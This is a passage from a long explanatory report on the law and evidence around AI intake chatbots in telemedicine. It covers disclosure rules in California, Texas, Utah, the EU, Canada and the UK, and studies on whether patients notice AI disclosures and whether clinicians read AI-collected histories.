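Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected that the Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law, would have to decide questions about clinical standards. The bill said the commissioner need not finally decide whether a worker had met those standards, but investigating a complaint could still have required the commissioner to form a view. Newsom's message didn't mention the ban on the superseding-cause defence. Unions won on seven of their nine AI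 bills (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*), so they had little reason to read the veto as general hostility.

Developers in California can therefore still argue that the clinician's failure broke the chain of causation. They may not often succeed, because a later mistake usually breaks the chain only if it was highly unusual or hard to foresee, and a busy clinician's failure to open a transcript is neither.

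AB 2575 might not have helped the woman much in any case. It had much the same exclusion for pre-visit preparation as AB 1979, so it might not have covered a history-only tool. The ban also referred to a failure to "override an output", which fits a clinician who accepts the software's wrong diagnosis better than one who never learns about a fever because the summary left it out.

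## What must patients be told, and do the notices work?

Disclosure means telling the patient that an AI is involved, what it does and how to reach a human. It can help the woman with burning urination before anything has gone wrong. If she knows that software took her history and that the doctor may see only a summary, she has a reason to mention the fever again when the doctor writes to her. Otherwise, she may think a nurse typed the questions and reasonably assume that a clinician already knows about the fever.

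A complete notice for an AI intake tool would contain four messages:

- You are talking to an AI.
- It does not diagnose or prescribe.
- A licensed clinician, named if possible, will decide.
- This is how you reach a human, and this is what happens to your data.

Different bodies of law govern these messages, so a service can comply with one law and still leave the patient poorly informed.

Recent disclosure statutes mostly concern the first message. None of those discussed below requires an intake tool to include a notice that it can't diagnose. Licensing law forbids the software to diagnose but doesn't require the notice. Services usually include one anyway, because it corrects a likely misunderstanding and protects them.

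Consent law and professional ethics mainly govern what patients must be told about who decides. A doctor generally needs informed consent to treat a patient, which means explaining the treatment, its significant risks and the alternatives. California also requires the provider to tell the patient that the visit will use telehealth and to get verbal or written consent to the remote visit, but the rule doesn't mention AI.

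Whether informed consent also covers the AI depends on how much the AI influenced the decision. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that clinicians disclose AI output they used as a reason for choosing or excluding an option, or for deciding how urgent the case is. A suggested diagnosis of bladder infection that the doctor adopts would clearly require disclosure. A history-only summary could require it too, if the doctor relied on it to decide that the woman didn't need urgent care. Under the proposal, patients would be told what the AI contributed and how a professional checked it, and a generic technology notice would be inadequate. The proposal is based on 21 sources coded by one author, and nobody has yet tested it with patients.

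In the United States, federal health privacy rules require most providers to give patients a privacy notice. A provider whose first service is electronic must send the notice automatically when the patient first asks for care. The notice doesn't have to mention AI. California's medical confidentiality law, which AB 1979 extends to health care chatbots, generally stops companies from selling medical information or using it for marketing without the patient's authorisation. These limits apply to the woman's transcript even if she never reads a privacy policy.

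### California's AB 3030

California's rule on what a patient must see during a medical chat is the most detailed in the United States. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about "patient clinical information", meaning information relating to a patient's health status. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), a digest of news from medical regulators.

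Each message needs a disclaimer that generative AI produced it, along with clear instructions for contacting a human provider, an employee or another appropriate person. The position of the disclaimer depends on the medium:

- In a letter or email, it goes prominently at the beginning.
- In an online chat, including "chat-based telehealth", it stays prominently on display throughout.
- In an audio exchange, the patient hears it at the start and at the end.
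- In a video, it stays on display throughout.

In a chat, a prominent label fixed above the text box would be enough, but a greeting that scrolls out of sight after three questions would not. A patient who hangs up halfway through a phone interview will hear only the opening disclaimer, but she will at least hear it while she can still ask for someone else.

State agencies and licensing boards enforce the law, which gives patients no express right to sue. Civil penalties for licensed facilities and clinics can reach $25,000 per violation, according to Wrigley's summary for the Future of Privacy Forum, *California AB 3030*.

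#### The AI's questions during the interview

Suppose the woman writes that her back aches, and a language model asks whether she has taken her temperature. AB 3030 almost certainly requires the disclaimer and contact instructions here, because the reply is a written message from generative AI, it concerns her health, and no clinician has seen it.

The law excludes administrative matters, but symptom intake doesn't seem to be one. The statute's examples are scheduling, billing and clerical business, and a question about fever isn't much like any of them. A company would have a better argument for exempting its first question, such as "What brings you here today?", because it contains no information about anyone's health. This would rarely matter in practice, because the disclaimer has to be on screen by the second question.

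The type of software makes a bigger difference. A fixed or branching questionnaire with prewritten questions isn't generative AI, so AB 3030 doesn't apply to it. The same may be true of a tool like the one at Cedars-Sinai if its statistical models only select from questions that people wrote. California law might therefore require the disclaimer in only one of two chat windows that look identical to the patient.

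The duty to disclose still applies if a clinician reads the transcript an hour later, since the questions reached the patient before anyone reviewed them. It would also apply if a second AI screened every reply, as in g-AMIE, because the reviewer has to be a licensed or certified human.

#### The message a clinician approves

After the interview, the software drafts a message telling the woman that she probably has a bladder infection and how to take the antibiotic. The doctor reads it, changes a sentence and sends it. AB 3030 exempts a message that generative AI wrote if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" it, so the practice doesn't have to tell her that AI drafted the message or include the contact instructions.

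The exemption has a sensible basis. A doctor who has checked and adopted a message is responsible for it, much as if an assistant had typed it, and a disclaimer might make the patient doubt sound instructions.

However, the exemption depends on a review that the patient can't see. If the doctor approves the message without reading it, the exemption doesn't apply and the practice has broken the law by omitting the disclaimer. The statute sets no minimum reading time and doesn't require the practice to document the review, so an investigator would need the software's logs. How often clinicians read what the software gives them therefore matters for disclosure as well as safety.

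The exemption also requires less checking than a patient might expect. The provider must read and review the "communication", but the law doesn't mention the transcript. A doctor could read the draft carefully, find that it matches the AI summary, and send it without learning about the fever. A regulator could argue that reviewing a medical message includes checking the facts behind it, but the text doesn't settle the point.

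AB 3030 also doesn't cover what the AI writes for the doctor. A California practice doesn't have to tell the woman under this law that software condensed her answers, or that it suggested bladder infection to the clinician. The Medical Board of California notes that the Medical Practice Act, the main law governing the state's physicians, requires no specific notice to patients about AI use either. (Nor did the notice to clinicians once proposed in AB 2575 become law.)

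### When the AI sounds like a clinician

A disclaimer does little good if the rest of the screen suggests that the patient is dealing with a human. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits terms, letters or phrases in an AI's advertising or functions that imply a licensed human is providing the care, advice, reports or assessments it offers. It also lets licensing boards enforce existing bans on protected professional titles against companies that develop or deploy AI. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. The law became operative on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*.

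An intake chat that introduced itself as "Nurse Emma, RN" would be a clear violation. Doctronic calls its product an "AI doctor", which is harder to judge. The word "AI" makes it difficult to argue that the company implies a human is answering, but a board might still argue that "doctor" is a protected title and that software can't hold the licence the title implies.

AB 489 refers to words and letters but doesn't mention pictures, so it is less clear whether the law covers a portrait of a woman with a stethoscope, unless a caption adds a title. The law also doesn't require companies to disclose anything. An intake tool with no name or title could comply without telling patients whether a person or software is asking the questions.

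### Texas, Utah and the European Union

Two Texas laws, one Utah law and one EU article differ on who must tell patients about the AI, when, and whether a clinician's review makes the notice unnecessary.

| Law | Who must tell the patient | When | Does a clinician's review remove the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | The hospital, clinic or practice | Throughout an online chat | Yes, for a message the clinician has read and reviewed |
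| Texas HB 149 | The provider of the care | By the date of the first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis | No set moment | No, the practitioner must do both |
| Utah Code, chapter 13-77 | The licensed professional | Before a written chat begins | Not expressly |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The company that supplies the AI under its own name | By the first interaction | Only if a human properly reviews the reply and sends it |

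#### Texas

HB 149 applies when a provider uses AI in relation to a health care service. In *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, the Texas Medical Association interprets the law as covering care in which the patient interacts with an AI system, which would include any AI intake chat. The provider must disclose the AI use to the patient or her personal representative, which is useful when a relative types the answers.

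The weak point of the Texas notice requirement is its timing. *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025) requires the notice no later than the date of the first service or treatment. If a patient answers the AI's questions on Monday and sees the doctor on Wednesday, a provider could argue that notice on Wednesday is soon enough, even though the AI interview is already over. A court might reject that argument because the notice must say that the patient "is interacting" with an AI, which makes little sense two days later.

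The notice must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, but the provider may deliver it through a hyperlink to another page. Only the state attorney general can bring a case, though licensing agencies have a limited role afterwards. A provider that fixes the problem within 60 days of a warning, and documents the fix, avoids the case. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't.

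SB 1188 covers practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment, according to Pierce in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*. A doctor who receives a differential diagnosis from the software has to disclose the use of AI, even if the patient never sees the list. If the software only takes a history, SB 1188 probably doesn't require disclosure, and HB 149 would be the law to check.

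Under SB 1188, a practitioner must review AI-generated records to standards set by the Texas Medical Board and must still tell the patient about the AI, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*. In California, by contrast, a doctor's review of a drafted message removes the need for a notice. The Texas approach fits AI intake better because a patient who knows about the AI can help check its work for errors the doctor may have missed.

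#### Utah

Utah's law is the closest fit for a tool that only collects information. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes any interaction that collects health data as "high-risk", whether or not the AI gives advice. In these interactions, a licensed professional must prominently disclose when AI takes part in the services. The disclosure must be made in writing before a written chat starts, or aloud at the start of a spoken one.

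Its definition of generative AI is narrower than California's, covering only software that produces unscripted outputs with "limited or no human oversight". A service might argue that a doctor's later review counts as oversight, although nobody oversees the questions while the patient answers them.

Utah also protects a company from enforcement if the AI itself discloses that it is AI at the start of the interaction and throughout. In ordinary consumer dealings, a business must disclose that it uses AI only if the person clearly asks. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation.

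#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, the EU postponed some of the Act's other deadlines in July but not this one. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the "provider" must design an AI system so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

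The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list health care chatbots among the systems covered. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give examples of inadequate notices. A company can't rely only on its terms and conditions or on a web link, so a notice that is sufficient in Texas could fail in France. It also isn't enough to call the software an "assistant" without saying that it is artificial, or to say only that the system "uses LLMs" (large language models).

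One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including health advice and conversations with elderly people or people who read poorly. An intake tool doesn't give advice, but the patients who use it are often old or ill, so a telemedicine service would be wise to repeat the notice. The Commission also warns about "banner blindness", in which people stop seeing a notice that is always there, and California's permanent disclaimer could have that problem.

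Article 50(1) still applies to a chat when a clinician has the option to step in. Replies fall outside it only when humans properly review and send them as the patient's main correspondents. The article also doesn't cover software that gives suggestions only to the doctor, because the patient isn't interacting with it. Italy has gone further on that point with a 2025 law that, according to Di Palma and colleagues, recognises a right to information about the use of AI in health care.

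### Canada and the UK

Neither Canada nor the UK appears to have a general statute like Article 50, so disclosure depends mostly on older privacy and consent rules. Under Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, consent is valid only if the person could reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of handing over the information. Several provinces have their own health privacy laws. Quebec requires a business to notify people when it makes a decision about them exclusively by automated processing, but this would not cover a visit in which a clinician decides.

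UK data protection law requires an organisation that collects someone's data to say who it is, why it wants the data, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. On consent, the Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that a doctor must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of reasonable alternatives. A patient could stretch *Montgomery* to argue that an unread AI history is a material risk, but the case is about the treatment, not how the doctor learned the facts.

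A British or Canadian service that let patients believe a nurse was typing would still be at fault, because its privacy notice would be misleading and its clinicians have professional duties of honesty. But neither country's general rules clearly require a sentence at the top of the chat disclosing the AI.

### Maple's notice, line by line

Maple's help page for patients about its AI intake assistant is better than many such notices, but it has gaps.

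| Maple's wording | What the patient learns, and what she doesn't |
|---|---|
| "you'll be guided through the process automatically" | The chat may simply appear. Maple doesn't mention a way to decline it. |
| "an administration feature" | This plays down the role of a text that may be most of what the clinician knows about her illness. |
| "summarizes and gathers information for our healthcare providers" | A clear account of the task, with no warning that a summary can leave things out. |
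| "does not provide medical advice, diagnose conditions or suggest treatments" | The best line on the page. It is short, complete and easy to understand. |
| "Only licensed healthcare providers can assess your symptoms" | She learns that a licensed person decides, but not who, or whether that person will speak to her. |
| "only shared with the healthcare providers reviewing your request" | A specific promise about who sees her answers. |
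| "We never use your data to train AI systems or models" | Another specific promise, on a point that worries many people. |
| "minimizes including identifiable information during AI processing" | Honest but vague, because "minimizes" doesn't mean "removes". |
| "When you register for a Maple account, you consent" | She may have registered months before she fell ill. Maple adds that it will make this clear in the chat. |
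| "Your healthcare provider will also have access to the transcript" | Access isn't the same as reading, and a patient could easily confuse them. |
| "You have full control and ownership over your information" | She can ask customer support to delete the record. Clinicians generally have to keep medical records for years, so a complete deletion may be impossible. |

Maple tells patients clearly that an AI asks the questions but doesn't diagnose, and that a licensed provider decides. Its page gives contact instructions only for deleting a record, not for reaching a human if a patient is struggling with the chat or getting worse. It also has no advice for emergencies.

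Maple also doesn't tell patients that its guide for clinicians makes clinicians responsible for checking the AI's summary with the patient. A patient who knew this could expect the clinician to go over her symptoms, and could raise the subject if the clinician didn't.

A help page is also the wrong place for the main notice, since a patient who feels ill will probably never open it. AB 3030 doesn't govern Maple's Canadian visits, but the page alone would not satisfy California's rule for chats or the Commission's guidelines. A short notice beside the text box could cover most of what matters:

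> You are chatting with an AI, not a person. It collects your answers and cannot tell you what is wrong. A licensed clinician will decide on your treatment and may see only a summary, so tell them again about anything that worries you. To reach our staff, press "Talk to a person". If you have trouble breathing or chest pain, call emergency services now.

The notice includes the sentence about the summary because it is true of many services. If clinicians at a service always read the full transcript, the service could say so in its notice.

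### Do patients want to know, and can they tell?

Patients can't reliably tell when they are reading an AI's words. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (2023), Nov, Singh and Mann showed 392 American adults answers to patients' questions, half from a chatbot and half from health care providers. Participants identified the source correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike patients opening a telemedicine app, they knew that half the answers came from a chatbot. The experiment used 2023 software, and newer models are probably harder to spot. A company that relies on the EU's exception for "obvious" AI would therefore be taking a risk.

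In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 2,000 American adults, and about 63% said it was "very true" that they wanted to be notified. Saying so in a survey takes no effort, so the figure doesn't predict how many would read a notice.

*Acceptance of Medical History-Taking Supported by Artificial Intelligence and Chatbots* (Haug, Currle and Weber, 2026) addresses intake more directly. It reports a German survey of about 1,000 people aged 18 to 74 in 2024 and about another 1,000 in 2025. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to use a history-taking chatbot averaged about 3.6 at the doctor's office and 3.5 at home. Respondents were mildly in favour of a tool most of them had never used, but the survey recruited them from an online panel, which probably leaves out the people least comfortable with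 a chat window.

In 2024, about a third of the respondents had at some time entered their medical history on a device at a doctor's office. Nearly a quarter of them said AI had been involved and about 59% said it hadn't, which leaves roughly one in six who didn't know whether the system they had used involved AI. Some of those who said yes may have been wrong, since Haug and colleagues describe history-taking chatbots as mostly prototypes at that stage. Nobody checked the answers against the software the practices used.

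### What happens to trust after disclosure

Services may worry that disclosing AI use will put patients off, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people. Everyone read the same advice, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. When the label mentioned AI, even alongside a doctor, people rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

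Disclosure had a much smaller effect on patients judging routine messages from a clinic. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina. Respondents slightly preferred the AI's drafts to human-written ones. Telling them that AI had written a message lowered satisfaction by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and over three-quarters were satisfied regardless. AB 3030 lets a clinic send such messages without a disclaimer once a clinician has reviewed them, but the Duke result suggests that disclosing AI use anyway would reduce patient satisfaction only slightly.

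Both studies used invented cases and concerned advice. An intake tool asks questions, so the more important effect would be on patients' answers. A patient might tell software about drinking or sexual symptoms that she would hide from a person, or she might write less because she thinks nobody is listening. Neither study measured these reactions, either of which could change the medical history.

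More detail can also change whether people agree. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence et al., 2025) examined 103 patients' willingness to consent to AI scribes. About 82% were willing after basic information, but the figure fell to 55% when they learned more about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. This is a better argument for detailed notices than for vague ones, because the missing information evidently mattered to about a quarter of the patients.

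Lower trust can help or harm a patient. The notice has worked if the woman trusts the chat less and so tells the doctor about her fever again, but it has done harm if she closes the app and stays at home with a kidney infection. A survey of trust can't distinguish between these outcomes.

### Do patients notice or understand?

No published study appears to have tested whether patients notice an AI intake disclosure during a real visit or can explain it afterwards. Research on ordinary online terms isn't encouraging. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy. One clause in the terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and another covered sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency. 98% of the students missed both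 clauses.

A one-line label beside a text box is much easier to read than a long contract, so these figures are more relevant to terms of service than to AB 3030's disclaimer. But they do support the European Commission's view that the notice should not appear only in the terms and conditions.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A service could randomly assign patients to a single opening notice, a permanent label, or a label with one reminder just before they submit their answers. Afterwards it would ask each patient whether she was talking to a person, whether the AI could diagnose her, who would decide, and how she could have reached a human. It would also count how many patients asked for a human, gave up, or repeated an important symptom to the clinician. These counts matter because patients may remember a notice without acting on it, and such a notice may satisfy the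 law without making the visit safer.

Such a study would need people who are old, ill, reading in a second language or typing for a relative. Students who skip the small print on a social network have the time and health to read it, but these people may not.

### Do notices push responsibility onto patients?

Critics can argue that a notice mainly protects the company, because a patient who continues after being warned that AI makes mistakes becomes partly responsible for them. For example, Mass General Brigham's terms of service warn that AI output may contain omissions. The woman can't act on that warning, because she doesn't see which facts reached the doctor and may not know that fever matters. She is also in pain and wants an antibiotic.

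A patient's agreement to AI intake may not mean much. Doctronic's patients must use the chat before they can see one of its physicians, so a patient who objects to the AI has to go elsewhere. AB 3030 requires that she be told how to contact a human, but it doesn't give her the right to have a human take her history. If she sues, the defendant might argue that she knew about the AI and ignored an instruction to call for help, and a jury could reduce her compensation as a result.

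Defenders of disclosure can reply that telling a patient about the AI doesn't lower the standard of care. Nothing in AB 3030 excuses a doctor who prescribes without an adequate examination. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from negligence liability that a hospital had required as a condition of admission. A notice in a chat window is therefore unlikely to waive a patient's right to sue for negligence. Under Utah's law, a business can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by pointing out that generative AI made the offending statement.

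Not telling the patient would also leave her worse off, because she would still bear the consequences of a bad summary without knowing that there was one. Di Palma and colleagues want disclosure alongside a duty on the organisation to give clinicians the information and time they need to check the AI, so that the patient's knowledge adds to the clinician's check instead of replacing it.

The reply is convincing for notices that give the patient something she can do, such as pressing a button to reach a human or telling the doctor about the fever again. It is much weaker for a general warning that AI can make mistakes, which worries her without giving her anything to do about it.

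## Do clinicians read what the AI collected?

Clinicians don't always read what the AI collected, and some never get the chance. Three studies of real patients give some idea of how often clinicians look at it. Researchers in Boston asked clinicians whether they'd had a chance to review the AI's material, and researchers in China timed how long specialists spent on it. At Cedars-Sinai, the researchers couldn't tell whether the physicians had looked.

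### A Boston clinic where some clinicians had no chance to read

Brodeur and colleagues ran the AMIE study at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from April to November 2025. Patients with an urgent appointment, in person or by telehealth, chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Research staff then emailed the clinician the transcript and AI summary, including the possible diagnoses that AMIE had given the patient. Of the 100 patients who finished the chat, 98 attended their appointment and were included in the analysis.

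The researchers sent each clinician a survey after the visit and got 60 back. In 16 of these (27%), the clinician reported having no chance to review the transcript or summary beforehand. There was no survey for the other 38 visits.

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that clinicians were able to review the AI's material in 73% of visits, but that figure covers only the visits with a survey. Across all visits, it would be 45% if clinicians had no chance to review the material in any of the visits without a survey, and 84% if they had a chance in all of them. Clinicians who hadn't seen the material had little to say about it and may have been less likely to fill in the survey, so the true figure could well be below 73%.

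The question on the form was "Did you have an opportunity to review the information provided by the AI", so a doctor who had only glanced at the email could truthfully answer yes. The form didn't cover the transcript and the summary separately, or record how long the clinician had spent on either. The woman with burning urination needs her doctor to open the transcript, because the summary leaves out her fever.

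Many of the clinicians who had the chance to read what the AI collected must have read at least some of it. In 25 of the remaining 44 surveys, they thought the AI chat had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. In 33, they found it helpful for preparing, and in four they found it somewhat unhelpful. The researchers also interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients. They compared AMIE's write-ups to the work of a third-year medical student and said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it verifying what AMIE had gathered. Review should work this way, but these ten had more practice with AMIE's output than their colleagues did.

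Much of the problem was logistical. AMIE ran outside the clinic's electronic records, and staff had to store each transcript securely before emailing it, which caused delays. Some clinicians disliked getting the material outside their usual preparation time because it meant reviewing the same patient more than once. A tool like Maple's, which shows the summary on the screen where the clinician accepts the case, would avoid the late email. The 27% figure is therefore a poor forecast for such services, though better software doesn't give clinicians more time to read.

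The study also shows that a clinician who relies on the booking note can miss what a patient wants to discuss. The researchers excluded two patients partway through the chat because a pregnancy or mental health concern had emerged. Both patients wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their chart.

#### When the patient saw a trainee

Of the 100 patients who finished the chat, 26 had appointments with residents, who are doctors still in training. A senior doctor (the attending physician) had to oversee the final plan for each of these visits. The researchers sent the transcript to the resident and not to the attending, because a resident could consult any of several attendings, and nobody knew in advance which one.

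The attending therefore depended on the resident's account of what AMIE had collected. If a resident had missed a fever in the transcript, the attending could have asked about it but could not have checked the transcript. Attendings routinely rely on a trainee's account of the history, but a service that counts a supervisor as a second check on the AI should let the supervisor see what the AI collected.

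#### The safety results and the physician watching

Seven internists took turns watching the chats live by video call, and the one watching was never the clinician who later saw the patient. They were to stop a chat if the patient asked, or if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm, but they never had to stop one.

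Supervisors spoke up three times, once to correct the date of an operation, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and once to explain when to seek emergency care. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced in October that the journal had published the study after peer review. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), published the same week, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, and mentions one made-up statement. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a correction.

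The result is encouraging but comes from a small group of fairly low-risk patients. None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. No patient needed emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would send a dangerously ill patient to hospital.

The live supervision also made it less risky for the treating clinician to skip the transcript, because the supervisor went over each chat with the patient afterward and corrected any errors. The woman with burning urination has no such supervisor, so if her doctor doesn't read the transcript, probably nobody will.

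Whether clinicians read the material also affects how to interpret the study's diagnostic results. AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and physicians who didn't know which list was whose rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses about equally. The physicians found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. But some clinicians had seen AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses, so those diagnoses weren't independent of it. In about a third of cases, the eventual diagnosis was the clinician's own judgement, and no test or specialist had confirmed it.

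### Unread notes before AI

Older forms of intake had the same problem, since they could help a patient only if someone read the answers. The Cornell Medical Index, a 1949 paper questionnaire with almost 200 yes-or-no questions, brought out relevant facts that physicians' interviews had missed, according to Brodeur and colleagues.

*Implementing practice-linked pre-visit electronic journals in primary care* (Wald and colleagues, 2010) measured how often clinicians opened forms that patients had filled in online before a visit. The study invited 2,027 patients to complete a form on subjects such as medicines, allergies and family history. About 70% submitted one, and clinicians opened the forms of about 71% of those patients. The researchers took this last figure from the system's own records, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but clinicians may have opened some forms without reading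 them.

Clinicians don't read everything their colleagues write either. In *Use of electronic clinical documentation*, Hripcsak, Vawdrey and colleagues (2011) found from a New York hospital's computer logs that other staff never opened 38% of nurses' notes or 16% of attending physicians' notes. A fair comparison would therefore measure how often clinicians read AI intake against how often they read notes written by people.

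Telemedicine services could produce similar figures from their own logs. They would need to count summaries and transcripts separately, because a combined count would not show whether a clinician who opened every summary had opened any transcripts. They could also record how long each text stayed open, although a clinician might leave a text open without reading it.

### Cedars-Sinai: did the physicians scroll down?

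In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues examined 461 video visits at Cedars-Sinai's virtual urgent care clinic in June and July 2024. The patients had respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, for which earlier work had found K Health's AI accurate. The AI recommended diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The researchers excluded 133 visits in which the AI gave no recommendations because it could not confidently determine whether the patient needed an emergency department.

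In 57% of the visits, the physician's decisions matched the AI's recommendations on every point the researchers compared. Expert physicians assessed all 199 visits with a mismatch and a random sample of 85 without one. They read the intake answers and a transcript of the video call, then rated the AI's recommendations and the physician's decisions on a four-point scale from optimal to potentially harmful.

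In results weighted to represent all 461 visits, the experts rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians' decisions in 20.8% of cases, lower in 11.3% and equal in 67.9%. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful.

The gap was widest for urinary symptoms, where the AI was rated better in 40.8% of cases and the physicians in 9.2%. For example, physicians sometimes failed to order urine tests for a patient with repeated infections, or chose a third-line antibiotic for a simple infection. The woman's doctor has to make similar decisions.

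There are good reasons to treat the comparison cautiously. K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted the data and took part in the rating. The raters could tell which recommendations came from the AI, and the study did not follow patients to see who got better. However, researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study, and those who led the interpretation kept control over it.

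The screen layout, however, is a larger problem for assessing oversight. The physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody knows how many did. Each result could therefore be interpreted in two ways, depending on whether the physicians saw the recommendations.

| Result | If the physician never saw the AI's advice | If the physician saw it |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed | Two independent opinions matched | The physician checked the advice and agreed, or just accepted it |
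| The AI did better | A physician working alone missed something | The physician saw better advice and didn't take it |
| The physician did better | A physician working alone made a good decision | The physician caught the AI's mistake |

A physician might not order a urine culture that the AI recommended, either because they never scrolled down to the advice or because they read it and dismissed it. Moving the advice to the top of the screen might help the patient only in the first case. The 20.8% may include both kinds of case, in unknown proportions.

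The 11.3% of cases also don't prove that physicians catch the software's mistakes, because the physicians may not have seen those mistakes. The 57% agreement doesn't show that physicians trusted the AI too much or too little, because two competent opinions about a sore throat will often match anyway.

Zeltzer and colleagues think their findings underestimate how much AI could improve care, because the screen made the advice easy to miss. That is plausible if most physicians missed it, but a better screen would improve care much less if most read the advice and disagreed. A record of which physicians scrolled down would have helped to show which happened.

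The study doesn't show whether physicians read the intake history either, although it came first on their screen. Some physicians did ask their own questions. One reason the raters gave for preferring a physician's decision was that the patient's story had changed between the chat and the video call. For instance, a patient might mention a recent COVID-19 infection only on the call.

### PreA: fifteen seconds per report

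The trial of PreA, a chatbot, in two Chinese hospitals comes closest to measuring whether clinicians read what the AI collected. Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 2,138 patients to use the chatbot on their own, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without using it. They analysed 2,069 patients, who saw 111 specialists in 24 fields. PreA's report gave the specialists a patient history, up to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

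The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on PreA's report before the consultation. In the group without PreA, they spent about four seconds on a report that gave only the patient's age and sex. They evidently looked at PreA's reports, but only briefly. The times varied little, so few specialists can have spent even half a minute.

At an ordinary speed, a person reads about 60 words of English in 15 seconds. PreA's reports were in Chinese and began from a long list of headings, including symptoms, past illness, family history, tests and treatment, along with a brief summary. Experienced specialists can skim, but most of them probably read the summary and the suggested diagnoses and skipped much of the rest. Doctors may read even less carefully in ordinary practice, because the researchers asked the specialists in the trial to rate each report's usefulness, which gave them a reason to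 look.

Fifteen seconds with the summary may be enough when the doctor is about to speak to the patient, but in an asynchronous visit, reading it may be the whole examination. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation. A clinician who prescribed for the woman after reading the summary for 15 seconds would have had almost no time to consider why it mentioned back pain but not fever.

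#### Did the specialists copy the report?

Tao and colleagues tested only indirectly whether specialists were copying from PreA. They trained a program to distinguish 576 clinical notes about patients who had used PreA from 300 about patients who hadn't. If specialists had been copying, the two groups of notes should have looked different.

The program couldn't tell PreA notes from the others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct, was 0.57 out of 1. Tossing a coin would score about the same with this mix of notes. The researchers also found no significant differences in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments that specialists recorded.

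Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists didn't directly adopt what the AI wrote. It is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial made copying difficult. The researchers chose to show specialists the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the notes. In many telemedicine services, including Maple, the AI's text goes straight into the record, and keeping it takes no effort.

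The test would also miss a doctor who accepted the AI's diagnosis and wrote it down in their own words, because "bladder infection" looks the same in a note whether the doctor worked it out or read it on a phone. The specialists' feedback suggests the reports did influence them. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 counted its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features.

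Basu (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, arguing that failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than directly measuring when doctors adopted, changed or rejected the AI's diagnoses. In a direct test, specialists could write down a provisional diagnosis after talking to the patient, then read the report and record what they changed. This would alter the normal order of a visit, but it would show how much the report influenced them.

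#### What a shorter visit could mean

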